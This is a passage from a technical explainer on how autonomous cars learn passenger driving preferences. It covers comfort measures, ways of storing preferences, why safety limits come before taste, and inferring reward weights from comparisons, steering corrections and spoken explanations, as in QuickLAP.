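So the car could still fail about 1% of the time. If a fleet met 10,000 such situations a week, that would mean about 100 failures. The same calculation for other numbers of tests gives:

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The tests have to be independent. If engineers take ten scenes and make 30 copies of each, moving the van by a centimetre every time, the copies of one scene will probably all pass or all fail. In the worst case, the 300 results are no more informative than ten, and the car could still fail 26% of the time. Engineers need different streets, vehicles and traffic, chosen in roughly the proportions the car will meet. The 1% limit applies only to the kinds of situation they sampled. If the simulator never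 produces a van with its door opening, engineers can't tell from 300 successes how the car would handle one.

Gong and colleagues' mathematical guarantee for PreSa has a similar limit. They prove that safety measured on a set of labelled clips gets closer to safety across all such clips as the set grows, if the clips are independent and come from the same source. They conclude that a policy that tests as safe will, with high confidence, remain safe in use. But a retrained car can drive itself into situations that the clips don't represent, which is the same problem that causes behavioural cloning to fail.

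Engineers also can't keep reusing the same 300 tests. If the car fails one, its failure rate could be as high as about 1.6%. Fixing that case and rerunning the set until everything passes doesn't bring the limit back to 1%, because the engineers have fitted the car to those tests. They should add the failed case to the regression tests and draw 300 new variations for the next version.

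## Choosing which preferences to learn and what they may not override

Before a car can act on a passenger's wish for a smoother ride, engineers have to define "smoother" in terms they can measure, because it could refer to the braking, the curves, the lane changes or the whole route. They also have to limit how far the car may follow that preference, because braking more gently increases its stopping distance and could endanger a pedestrian.

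### Measuring comfort

Complaints about how a ride feels often concern acceleration or jerk, which is how quickly the acceleration changes. A car that reaches 2 m/s² of braking in half a second has a jerk of 4 m/s³. If it takes two seconds, the jerk is 1 m/s³, and the passenger feels a steady pull instead of a jolt.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) measures the gap to the vehicle ahead as time headway, the distance divided by the car's own speed. A gap of 24 m is two seconds at 12 m/s but one second at 24 m/s, so a preference stored in metres would correspond to a shorter headway as the car speeds up.

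Motion sickness is harder to measure because it builds up during the ride. The vibration standard ISO 2631-1 filters the acceleration to pick out the slow movements that make people sick, then calculates a dose:

dose = √(∫ a² dt)

Here a is the filtered acceleration and t is time, so a ride four times as long has twice the dose. This formula gives every passenger on the same ride the same dose. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts one passenger's rating on a scale from 0, for no symptoms, to 10, for vomiting. The prediction depends on how susceptible the passenger is and on whether they look inside the car, look outside or keep their eyes closed. In simulation, the same passenger's average rating was 0.24 with low susceptibility and 0.55 with high susceptibility, at almost the same speed.

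| What the passenger notices | Quantity | Reference value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push or pull as the speed changes | Acceleration along the road | 2.2 m/s² speeding up, 4.0 m/s² braking | Planning limits of Mo and colleagues |
| A sideways force in curves | Lateral acceleration | 2.2 m/s² | Planning limit of Mo and colleagues |
| A jolt as braking begins | Jerk | 2.5 m/s³ above 72 km/h | ISO 15622, the standard for adaptive cruise control |
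| A car that follows too closely | Time headway | At least 2 s on fast roads | UK Highway Code |
| Nausea | Sickness rating, 0 to 10 | Noticeable discomfort from about 1 | Mo and colleagues |

Most of these values are design settings or safety advice, so they don't show what a typical passenger finds comfortable. Braking at 4 m/s² stops a car travelling at 50 km/h in about three and a half seconds, which many people would call hard braking.

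Route smoothness needs a simpler measure, such as the number of turns and stops. Suppose one route takes 14 minutes with nine turns and six stops, and another takes 17 minutes with four turns and two stops. A passenger who picks the second gives up three minutes to avoid five turns and four stops, or at least 20 seconds for each on average. One choice doesn't show whether the turns or the stops bothered them. Tolerance for interruption can be measured in prompts per hour. The drivers in Porsche's study intervened every 1.7 minutes, so a car that prompted them about every intervention would have done so about 35 times an hour.

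Learning more preferences doesn't always help. Mo and colleagues taught their controller simulated passengers' priorities for speed, acceleration and sickness, then repeated the training with speed and only one of the other two. The version with all three measures scored best in one of nine scenarios, while each of the simpler versions scored best in four. Hard acceleration also makes people sick, so those two measures tend to rise together, and several sets of weights can explain the same choices. Each scenario had only four test drives, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, a team with few answers from a passenger should probably start with two or three things that the passenger can feel and the car can change separately.

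### Should the car drive like its owner?

An obvious way to learn someone's taste is to record their driving and copy it. Norzam and colleagues (2022) argue that the friendliest automated car would mirror human driving style as far as possible. Basu and colleagues tested a similar idea with 15 students in a simulator. The students first drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, the car drove them through parts of it in a defensive style, an aggressive style, their own style and another participant's. The researchers changed the scenery and the order of the manoeuvres so nobody would recognise their own drive.

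The students preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to choose the style they believed was theirs, but this belief had little to do with how they had actually driven. Yusof and colleagues (2016) had also found that people wanted an automated car to drive defensively, whereas Griesche and colleagues (2016) and Ma and Zhang (2021) found more support for a car that drives like its driver.

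Some of this disagreement may depend on how researchers determine a person's driving style. For example, a man might think of himself as a calm driver but leave one-second gaps, and want the car to leave two. His preference would match his style if researchers asked him to describe his driving, but not if they measured it. Who takes part also matters, because a cautious driver who wants a cautious car fits both theories. In the study by Basu and colleagues, 12 of the 15 participants were 18 to 24 years old. The participants sat at a table in front of a projection screen and felt none of the forces of driving, so the aggressive style might have appealed to them even less in a real car.

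The situation also affects what people want. Basu and colleagues found that preferences depended on the driving task. Sajednia, Akash and colleagues report in *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* that preferences also depend on how much someone trusts the car. Porsche's drivers, who mostly wanted more speed, might want a calmer ride in the back of a robotaxi.

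A recording of someone's driving is weak evidence of how they want to be driven. It is safer to give new passengers a fairly defensive ride and adjust it based on their feedback.

### Four ways to store a preference

Kalabić, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2019), in *Learning autonomous vehicle passengers' preferred driving styles using g-g plots*, store a preference as limits on acceleration. While the car is speeding up, it has to satisfy this condition:

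|a_x / a_max|ᵖ + |a_y / c_max|ᵖ ≤ 1

Here a_x is the acceleration along the road, a_y is the sideways acceleration, and a_max and c_max are the passenger's respective limits on them. When the car brakes, a separate limit replaces a_max. The exponent p controls how much of both the passenger accepts at once. Suppose the braking and sideways limits are both 3 m/s², and the car enters a curve while braking at 1.5 m/s². Its sideways acceleration may then reach 2.6 m/s² if p = 2, but only 1.5 m/s² if p = 1.

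Three people tested this in a moving chair in front of a screen. During each manoeuvre, they pressed a button to answer a question such as "Did you like the braking?" A yes raised the limit and a no lowered it. When someone's answer changed, the algorithm treated the current value as a boundary and took smaller steps. With boundaries at 2.5 and 3 m/s², for example, the next step is at most 0.618 × 0.5, or 0.31 m/s².

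Kalabić and colleagues report that the method settled on each person's preferred style, but testing three people can't show how much passengers in general differ. The boundaries can only move inwards, so one accidental press may permanently exclude a value that the passenger would have liked. The chair's controller also filtered out any lasting tilt, while the simulated car took its curves at a constant sideways acceleration. Participants may therefore have felt the start of a curve much better than the steady force in the middle.

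These limits are the same on every road, whereas *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) lets riders write rules for particular situations. Each rule has an event that starts it, any further conditions, one or more actions and, optionally, an event that ends it. For example, when the car detects another vehicle at night, a rule can dip the headlights and lower the maximum speed by 5 km/h until the other vehicle has gone. Rules can also set following distances and acceleration ranges.

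The researchers added μDrive to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and replayed ten simulated scenarios that Apollo had handled badly. Apollo followed the traffic rules in every run with μDrive, but in at most 40% of runs of any scenario without it. However, the researchers intervened knowing what had gone wrong, and they report no test with ordinary riders. A rider would have to foresee each situation, and the car would have to detect it. Apollo couldn't tell whether the junction ahead was jammed, for instance. Rules can also conflict. If an active rule sets the maximum speed to 30 km/h, μDrive won't activate another that sets it to 40.

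*RESPOND* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) stores a person's corrections, so nobody has to write rules. The system divides the area around the car into 15 cells and rates the risk in each. It shows the person these ratings and its proposed action, and the person can choose a different action. If they choose to accelerate, the system may store the pattern "if the risk in front is below 0.6, accelerate" and reuse it in similar traffic. After about 20 steps of feedback, a simulated car drove in a sportier style and averaged 19.4 m/s instead of 16.9 m/s. The actions are coarse, however, so a correction can tell the car to accelerate but not how hard.

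With a learned profile, people don't have to give feedback during the ride. For *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), thirty people answered questions about their background and driving habits, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator. A model learned to turn each person's answers into a list of numbers that was closer to the list computed from their own driving than to the lists computed from other people's. A vision-language-action (VLA) model then used the list from the person's answers to adjust its speed and steering.

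The paper gives detailed results for four drivers, two of whom the researchers had left out when they trained the VLA to match individual styles. A classifier matched simulated drives to the correct group of similar drivers 92% of the time for each of the two familiar drivers and 83% of the time for each of the two new ones. Ten evaluators rated how closely the simulated drives resembled each driver's own, and the average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10.

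A profile like this can include habits the person couldn't describe, but nobody can look up a braking limit in it. Because the numbers come from the questionnaire, two new users who give identical answers get identical driving. The evaluators judged whether the car drove like a particular person, which doesn't show whether that person would enjoy riding in it.

| Form | What it can express | What it cannot express |
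|---|---|---|
| Acceleration limits | The most force a passenger accepts | Different wishes on different roads, or a choice of route |
| Written rules | An exact wish for a particular situation | Anything the rider didn't foresee or the car can't detect |
| Stored corrections | Bolder or calmer choices in similar traffic | How hard to brake or turn |
| Learned profile | Habits a person can't put into words | A limit that someone can read and check |

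### Why a weighted sum can't replace a limit

Preference weights represent trade-offs well, such as how much speed a passenger would give up for gentler cornering, but they represent limits poorly.

Suppose a passenger wants to go as fast as possible but never above 2 m/s² in a curve. Engineers could try to express this with a score for each curve:

score = v − w × v²/R

Here v is the speed, R is the radius of the curve, v²/R is the sideways acceleration and w is its weight. The score is highest at v = R/(2w). On a bend of 50 m radius, a weight of 2.5 gives exactly what the passenger wants, which is 10 m/s and 2 m/s². On other bends, the same weight goes wrong:

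| Radius | Speed with the highest score | Sideways acceleration | Fastest speed within the passenger's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 5 m/s | 1 m/s² | 7.1 m/s |
| 50 m | 10 m/s | 2 m/s² | 10 m/s |
| 100 m | 20 m/s | 4 m/s² | 14.1 m/s |

The car is needlessly slow on the tight bend and reaches twice the passenger's acceleration limit on the wide one. Engineers could raise the weight to about 3.5 to correct the wide bend, but the car would then take the tight one at 3.5 m/s, half the speed the passenger would accept. Squaring the acceleration in the score reduces the error, but if the score is right for the 50 m bend, the car still reaches about 2.5 m/s² on the 100 m bend. A limit solves the problem because the car then picks the fastest speed that keeps v²/R at or below 2 m/s².

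Mo and colleagues show a similar failure with an invented passenger, Zoey. She likes speed, but her satisfaction score drops to −1,000 or lower once her predicted sickness rating reaches 1. With the learned weights, the highly susceptible version of Zoey stayed below 1 in three of four test drives. In the fourth, her rating peaked at 1.079 and remained at 1 or above for 7.75 seconds. This lowered her average score over the four drives to −33.250, compared with 0.746 under the original equal weights. Her average sickness rating was only 0.647, so an engineer who checked only that average would have missed the problem.

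### Law and collision avoidance come first

A weighted sum is even less suitable for safety, because a large enough gain in speed can outweigh any fixed penalty for risk. Engineers can instead apply taste as a second step:

1. The car rules out every path that breaks the law or comes too close to a collision.
2. It uses the passenger's preferences to choose among the paths that remain.

Mo and colleagues' controller gives collision risk a fixed weight, so learning a passenger's preferences can't lower that weight. Preferences still affected the safety margin. Among the highly susceptible passengers, the shortest predicted time to a collision in each drive averaged 1.6 seconds for Alice, who cared only about speed, and 3.8 seconds for Bob, who also cared about comfort. Each average comes from four drives and uses a deliberately cautious estimate of when two vehicles would collide, but the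 difference is large.

In *Drive My Way*, an instruction to drive aggressively changes the training reward so that a shorter time to collision counts as safe. The success rate in simulation was 67.4% with aggressive instructions and 71.6% with conservative ones. To prevent such a loss, RESPOND uses personal corrections only when the risk in front of and behind the car is below 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of 30-second drives without a collision still fell from 100% to 80% in the sporty style, probably because accelerating can be harmless at one moment but leave the car too close to another vehicle a few seconds later. The car therefore has to check an action's consequences as well as the present risk.

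μDrive lets riders switch off legal safeguards. One action makes the car stop complying with a traffic sign, and another stops it from slowing down for obstacles. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that letting the car ignore rules may be dangerous in general, but suggest it may help in emergencies. A company could reserve such exceptions for its own engineers. The company would also have to check riders' beliefs about the law. For example, one rule lets the car drive 10 km/h faster on a motorway in Madeira in good weather, and the paper cites a Reddit post for this permission.

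Tesla's driving profiles show how a company can present a breach of the law as a driving style. The description of its Assertive profile said the car might perform rolling stops. The software could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the feature. Many people drive this way, and the car did so only at low speed, but the feature relied on the car having detected everyone at the junction, and a full stop gives it more time to notice someone it has missed. In October 2025, NHTSA said it was gathering information from Tesla about a faster profile called Mad Max, though such an inquiry is not a finding that the profile was unsafe or illegal.

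The same reasoning applies to the Porsche drivers who went above the speed limit. A driver who presses the accelerator is responsible for speeding on that occasion. If the car learned to speed there by itself, it would repeat the offence on every trip.

Strict rules can leave a car stuck, for instance when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line. Human drivers usually cross the line when the road is clear, and the car may need to do so too. The company should decide in advance which rules the car may break and in what order, and a passenger's impatience shouldn't affect that decision.

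Comfort limits have to give way more often, because a car may need to brake hard or swerve to avoid a crash. Mo and colleagues' controller has a separate safety supervisor that checks the next 1.5 seconds for collisions and for leaving the road, and replaces the planned command if it finds a problem. The car never collided in 3,492 one-minute simulated drives. On 49 occasions, the supervisor found no command that passed its checks, so it chose the one that delayed the predicted problem the longest.

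The car also exceeded its nominal motion limits 106 times, or about once every 33 minutes. The supervisor caused only 16 of these breaches. The other 90 happened when the planner failed to find a solution and a simple fallback took over, which kept the speed constant and steered straight ahead. The fallback didn't enforce the limits. The highest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², more than five times the limit of 2.2 m/s² and more than ordinary road tyres can usually provide. The simulation didn't model tyre grip, so the car didn't skid.

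Before testing such a controller on a road, engineers need to separate the limits of passenger comfort from the car's physical limits. An emergency manoeuvre may exceed the comfort limits but never the physical ones, and both the supervisor and the fallback must check this. Mo and colleagues also conclude that both mechanisms must enforce the motion limits before anyone builds the system. Their successes are preliminary because they used formulas instead of real passengers. Average satisfaction rose in seven of the nine scenarios, but in two of those seven, only one of the four test drives improved.

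### Passengers who disagree and people outside the car

All four ways of storing a preference assume that the car serves one person at a time. Suppose a taxi carries both the hurried passenger and the one who dislikes sideways force, whose weights led to opposite choices at the bend in the first section. If the car averages their scores, 12 m/s and 8 m/s come out almost equal, but either speed leaves one passenger happy and the other uncomfortable. The scores also may not be comparable, because 0.2 could mean mild annoyance for one passenger and nausea for another.

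It makes sense for the car to follow the strictest comfort limit among its passengers. If one passenger accepts 3 m/s² in a curve and the other only 2 m/s², the stricter limit lowers the speed on a 100 m bend from 17.3 to 14.1 m/s. This adds 1.3 seconds over 100 m of road, while the sickness it may prevent could last much longer than the ride. When a choice doesn't involve a limit, such as which of two routes to take, the car can ask the passengers to agree or use its default.

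The strictest limit shouldn't always apply, though. A passenger who wanted the car never to exceed 30 km/h could double everyone else's travel time. Companies can prevent this by restricting each limit to a fixed range. They also need to know who is in the car. The person who books a robotaxi may be sending a child or an elderly parent, who would then get the account holder's sporty profile without having chosen it. When the car doesn't know who is travelling, the default profile is the better choice.

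People outside the car have no profile, but they bear some of the consequences. When the car follows closely, the driver ahead shares the risk of a rear-end collision without any benefit. When *Drive My Way* received an aggressive instruction in emergency-braking scenarios, the average gap fell for all four drivers, in one case from 21.0 m to 18.2 m.

Defensive preferences can also affect others. For example, a car that waits for a very long gap at a junction delays everyone behind it. A company could apply Huang and colleagues' goal of disturbing the traffic behind as little as possible to personal settings. It could set a minimum following time for safety and a maximum waiting time when the road is clear, and let passengers choose only within those limits.

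The distance a car keeps from a cyclist shouldn't depend on the passenger. If the company sets it at 1.5 m, that applies to hurried and patient passengers alike. Their rides can still differ, because the patient passenger's car may stay behind the cyclist while the hurried passenger's car overtakes as soon as there is enough room.

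## Inferring a person's priorities from corrections, comparisons and speech

Few passengers could say how many seconds of travel time they would give up for a gentler curve. If a car stores their preferences as numerical weights, engineers have to infer those weights from things people find easy, such as picking the better of two rides, turning the steering wheel or saying what bothered them. This requires a model of how someone with given weights would behave. The system then looks for the weights that best explain what the person did, so errors in the model make the weights wrong too.

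### Picking the better of two rides

Suppose a passenger tries two rides, A and B, and picks one. If the system assumed that people always pick the ride with the higher score, one careless answer could permanently rule out the passenger's true weights. Researchers therefore usually assume that people make mistakes, and make more of them when the rides are nearly equal:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

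Here d is A's score minus B's. With equal scores, d is 0 and the chance of choosing A is 50%. If A scores 1 higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 gives 73%. An advantage of 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. The formula is the two-option case of the noisy-rational, or Boltzmann-rational, model, in which the chance of any choice is proportional to the exponential of its score.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which ride scores higher, but it does change how consistent the formula expects the person to be. At the bend in the first section, the hurried passenger's scores were 0.26 for 12 m/s and 0.13 for 8 m/s. With an advantage of 0.13, she would pick the faster ride only 53% of the time. If she picks it much more often than that, her weights have to be larger. With weights ten times as large for all three invented passengers, one answer in favour of 12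 m/s has this effect:

| Passenger | Advantage of 12 m/s | Chance of choosing it | Probability after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 1.3 | 79% | 43% |
| Dislikes sideways force | −1.3 | 21% | 12% |
| Dislikes braking | 1.6 | 83% | 45% |

The system starts by treating the three passengers as equally likely. It multiplies each starting probability by the chance of the observed answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A dislike of sideways force now looks unlikely, but the other two passengers remain almost equally likely. Repeating the question wouldn't help much, because if the passenger picked 12 m/s again, the probabilities would be 46%, 3% and 51%. The system needs a different pair of rides, such as one with early, gentle braking and one with late, firm braking, and choosing that pair well is a separate problem.

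Research systems usually consider a continuous range of weights instead of three candidates. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that learns a reward function for driving from comparisons, choosing each pair so that the answer eliminates as much of the remaining range as possible. It reached the desired reward function faster than methods that didn't choose or generate questions this way. But even a well-chosen comparison has only two possible answers, so it provides little information. A correction can provide more because it has a direction and a size.

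### Turning a correction into new weights

Control software for robot arms has traditionally treated a push from a person as a disturbance. When someone pushes down an arm that is carrying a mug too high, the arm gives way but rises again when they let go. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposed using the push as evidence of what the robot should do, since the person would have no reason to push if the robot's reward function were right. *Physical interaction as communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) starts from the same premise. In a car, the equivalent would be turning the steering wheel.

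To get from the push to new weights, the system first works out the path that the person seems to want. It takes the planned path, ξ_R, and bends it in the direction of the push to get the corrected path, ξ_H. Then it applies the noisy-rational model. People are more likely to ask for a path with a high score, but less likely to ask for one that is far from the planned path, because a bigger push takes more effort:

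chance of ξ_H ∝ exp(θᵀΦ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

Φ adds up each feature along the path, θ is the list of weights, and λ sets how much effort matters. Turning this into a true probability requires a sum over every path the person could have asked for. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum using the paths close to the planned one, which leaves only the difference in features between the two paths:

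ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)

They also assume that the right weights probably lie near the current ones, θ_old, with a variance of α. For a single correction, the best new weights are the ones that maximise

θᵀΔΦ − ‖θ − θ_old‖² / (2α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔΦ − (θ − θ_old)/α = 0, and therefore

θ_new = θ_old + αΔΦ

So the weights move in the direction the person changed the features. The effort term drops out because it doesn't contain the weights. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights and continues the task.

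Ten people tested this on a real robot arm carrying a cup. They had to get the arm to hold the cup upright, keep it low over the table or keep it away from a laptop. The learning arm did the tasks significantly better than an arm that returned to its original path after every push, and it needed less force and contact time. The average rating of how well the robot understood people rose from 1.70 to 5.10 on a seven-point scale. Participants did not find the learning arm significantly more predictable, and one reported that a hard enough push sometimes seemed to switch it into another mode.

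The arm's problem was much simpler than a car's. In each task, the reward function had only two features, the arm's speed and the one the participant had to correct, so the system had few ways to misinterpret a push.

### Why one nudge changes several weights

A turn of the wheel usually changes several features at once. Suppose a car plans to pass close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away from it. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The correction raises cone distance by 0.5 but lowers lane alignment by 0.5, because the car moves away from the centre of its lane. With α = 1, the weight on each feature changes by the same amount as the feature itself.

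The driver only wanted more room around the cone. But if both weights started at 1, staying centred now counts half as much as before, even on roads without cones. Two more corrections like this one would lower the lane weight to −0.5, and the car would gain points for leaving the centre of its lane.

The steering alone doesn't show which of the two changes the driver cared about. Someone who only wanted to change lanes could have made the same movement. Braking is also ambiguous, since a driver who slows down beside roadworks may be worried about the workers or may think a lower speed limit applies.

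Later corrections can repair some of the damage. If the car starts to wander and the driver steers it back to the centre, the lane weight rises again. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* points out that earlier methods learned from corrections one at a time, as if they were independent, although people often make several connected corrections to fix one problem.<br>

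When a driver steers around a cone and then back to the centre of the lane, both movements are part of one request, and the 2021 paper argues that learning from each separately loses information. But until the driver makes the second movement, the car drives with the wrong weight on lane position, a mistake that a few words from the driver could have prevented.

### Combining the wheel with a few words

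Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *QuickLAP*, let the driver explain the correction while making it. If someone says "stay away from the cones" as they steer, QuickLAP works as follows:

1. It calculates how the correction changed each feature.
2. Speech recognition turns the driver's words into text. A language model receives the text and the feature changes, and marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). This list is the attention mask.
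3. A second request asks the language model how much each weight should change and how confident it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The suggested change is the shift, μ.
4. QuickLAP converts the attention mask into a prior precision, Λ, which is how strongly each weight resists change. Irrelevant features get a high precision. It converts the confidence into a language variance, σ², which is low when the language model is confident.
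5. It calculates the change in each weight separately.

The rule for the last step is:

change = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

It comes from the same kind of derivation as the rule for corrections alone, with an extra term for the words. For each feature, the best change c maximises

cΔΦ − Λc²/2 − (μ − c)²/(2σ²)

The first term favours a change that fits the steering, the second keeps the weight near its old value, and the third keeps the change near the suggested shift. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule, so QuickLAP can compute the new weights in one step.

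In the cone example, suppose the language model marks only cone distance as relevant and outputs a suggested increase of 0.8 in its weight. A relevant feature has a prior variance of 1, so its prior precision is also 1.

| | Cone distance | Lane alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Feature change from the steering, ΔΦ | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Prior precision, Λ | 1 | 100 |
| Language variance, σ² | 0.1 | 10 |
| Suggested shift, μ | 0.8 | 0 |
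| Weight change from the correction alone | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weight change with QuickLAP | +0.77 | −0.005 |

The calculations for the last row are:

cone distance: (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.8) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.85 / 1.1 ≈ 0.77

lane alignment: (10 × (−0.5) + 0) / (100 × 10 + 1) = −5 / 1,001 ≈ −0.005

The attention mask keeps the lane weight nearly fixed, because at a precision of 100 the steering can barely change it. About 94% of the change in the cone weight comes from the suggested shift and 6% from the steering. If the driver had only said "careful!" and the language variance had been 10, the cone weight would have risen by 0.53, almost the same as without any words.

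QuickLAP also caps each weight's shift at five times the size of the feature change, to keep it from jumping. As a side effect, saying "slower" while only turning the wheel may have little or no influence on the speed weight, because the correction hardly changed the speed.

The researchers' setup took about a second to record the audio, one to two seconds to transcribe it and 0.4 to 1.5 seconds for each of the two requests to the language model. The total is 2.8 to 6 seconds, during which a car at 12 m/s travels 34 to 72 m. The new weights would usually arrive too late for the current cone but in time for the next one. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster models could bring the delay below a second.

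### From simulated drivers to real ones

In simulation, the researchers knew the driver's true weights because they had chosen them. They generated the corrections by running the planner with those weights, and paired them with six phrases that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". To measure the error, they scaled the learned and true weights to the same overall length, so that only the relative importance of the features counted, and averaged the squared differences. An earlier version of the paper, *QuickLAP* (2025), gives the errors after four corrections:

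| Scene | Correction alone | With attention mask only | QuickLAP | Reduction from correction alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone, two lanes | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle, two lanes | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's headline figure, an error reduction of over 70%, matches the results in the two simpler scenes. Averaged over all four scenes, the error fell by 59%, from 0.514 to 0.209. The reductions were much smaller in the two scenes with other cars, which are closer to ordinary traffic.

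Even vague words helped, though the average error was higher with "Be careful" (0.277) than with "Steer clear of the cone" (0.167). A version that used only the language model's suggestions did about as well as the full method, but the language model was still given data on how the steering changed the features. Without that information, it often failed to identify what vague phrases referred to.

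Fifteen people then used a steering wheel, pedals and a microphone to teach a simulated car. The researchers describe them as non-experts, though many had a technical background. Participants first watched the behaviour they had to teach, which gave the researchers a correct answer to measure against. They then corrected the car and watched what it had learned.

| Method | Error | Understandability, seven-point scale |
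|---|---|---|
| Correction alone | 0.58 | 2.03 |
| Language model's suggestions alone | 0.57 | 3.40 |
| QuickLAP | 0.46 | 3.83 |

QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either alternative, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it significantly more understandable than learning from corrections alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

The drop from 0.58 to 0.46 is 21%, far less than in simulation. This is partly because the study left out the scene with a single cone. But in the three scenes it used, QuickLAP had still cut the simulated error by 54%, from 0.45 to 0.21.

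Most of the rest probably comes from how people talk and steer. The simulated phrases were about avoiding something, which corresponds directly to a feature such as cone distance. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane" without giving a reason. When the language model's interpretation of such a remark is uncertain, QuickLAP relies more on the steering, which is also ambiguous.

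One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. In the worked example, this mistake would make the change in cone distance −0.5 instead of +0.5. The correction alone would lower the cone weight by 0.5. QuickLAP would raise it by 0.68 if the language variance were 0.1, but lower it by 0.38 if the variance were 10. The researchers report that QuickLAP avoided the wrong change in the real case. It also handled a participant saying "coin" instead of "cone", because the language model had information that the scene contained a cone.

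Every participant was copying a demonstration, so the study shows that people can teach QuickLAP a given way of driving. Learning their own preferences could be harder, because someone without a clear target may correct the car less consistently. Abi Nader and colleagues consider a single target realistic for driving, where people often follow the same road rules. But people can follow the same rules and still prefer different ways of driving, as Porsche's drivers showed at roundabouts.

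### When the car lacks the right feature

If the driver steers to avoid a pothole beside the cone, but the car has no feature for potholes, the correction raises the weight on cone distance. Bajcsy and colleagues took the list of features as given. QuickLAP's driving experiments also used a fixed list of up to six features, which included puddles but not potholes.

A driver's words can at least reveal a missing feature. If the driver says "mind the pothole" and the car has no feature for potholes, an accurate language model should mark every existing feature as irrelevant, and the weights would hardly change. Engineers could collect such remarks and add the missing feature. A less accurate language model might choose puddles as the nearest match, and the car would start avoiding puddles needlessly.

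Giving up the fixed list makes the reward function less structured, and Biyik, Huynh and colleagues note in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that such functions can need a tremendous amount of data. A passenger who answers a few questions a week can't supply that much. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) describe a similar problem with earlier methods that combine several kinds of feedback, which needed either advance knowledge of the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path.

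The system can also be wrong about which options the person had, the problem named in the title of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). A passenger who chooses to take a bend at 12 m/s rather than 8 m/s may want the car to start slowing earlier and more gently. If the car never offered that ride, it shouldn't conclude from her choice that she doesn't mind sideways force.

### When people's mistakes follow a pattern

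The noisy-rational model assumes that people make random mistakes, but many real mistakes are systematic. A driver who speeds up towards a red light and then brakes hard may just not be looking far ahead. A system that treats the whole manoeuvre as planned would infer that the driver doesn't mind hard braking.

*Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates the problem with a short-sighted person in a simple grid world who heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a more distant one. The noisy-rational model would infer that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. In tests that included a driving task, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrational behaviour did. When the system knew how the person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes improved the inference. For example, someone who always picks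 ride A might prefer it slightly or enormously, but if they pick it 73% of the time, its advantage works out to 1 under the comparison formula.

Nobody has a perfect model of human behaviour, so it matters how accurate the model needs to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) examined this question and found that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. The comparison formula shows how small differences can matter. If a person picks ride A 74% of the time instead of 73%, its inferred advantage rises by only about 0.05, but if they pick it 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the advantage rises by 2.3.

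Those damaging biases are adversarial, however, meaning someone designed them to do harm. Hong and Bhatia also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so better models of people would reliably lower the limit on how wrong the weights can be. They checked their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

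How much this reassures engineers depends on the biases of real drivers, which can be large. The update from a physical correction has no term for effort, so it can't account for controls that make it easier to ask for more speed than for less, as those in Porsche's test cars do. It would also treat a pedal pressed hard out of annoyance as a wish for a large change.

Engineers can prevent some biases without modelling them. If passengers tended to favour whichever ride they tried second, as if it had an extra 0.5 points, they would choose it 62% of the time even when both rides were equally good. Showing each pair in random order brings the average back to 50%. Similarly, making the controls for "faster" and "slower" equally convenient would make passengers' corrections less distorted.

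### When the language model is too confident

QuickLAP needs the suggested shifts to be right on average and the confidence scores to match their accuracy. Abi Nader and colleagues call this calibration an open challenge, and they haven't formally tested what happens when the confidence scores are wrong. In the worked example, if the language model misread the driver's words as a complaint about lane keeping, with a shift of −0.8, a precision of 1 and a variance of 0.1, the lane weight would fall by 0.77 instead of 0.005.

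The language model also receives the feature changes before generating a suggested shift. If that shift only repeats information from the steering, QuickLAP counts the same evidence twice, first as a correction and then as apparent support from the driver's words.

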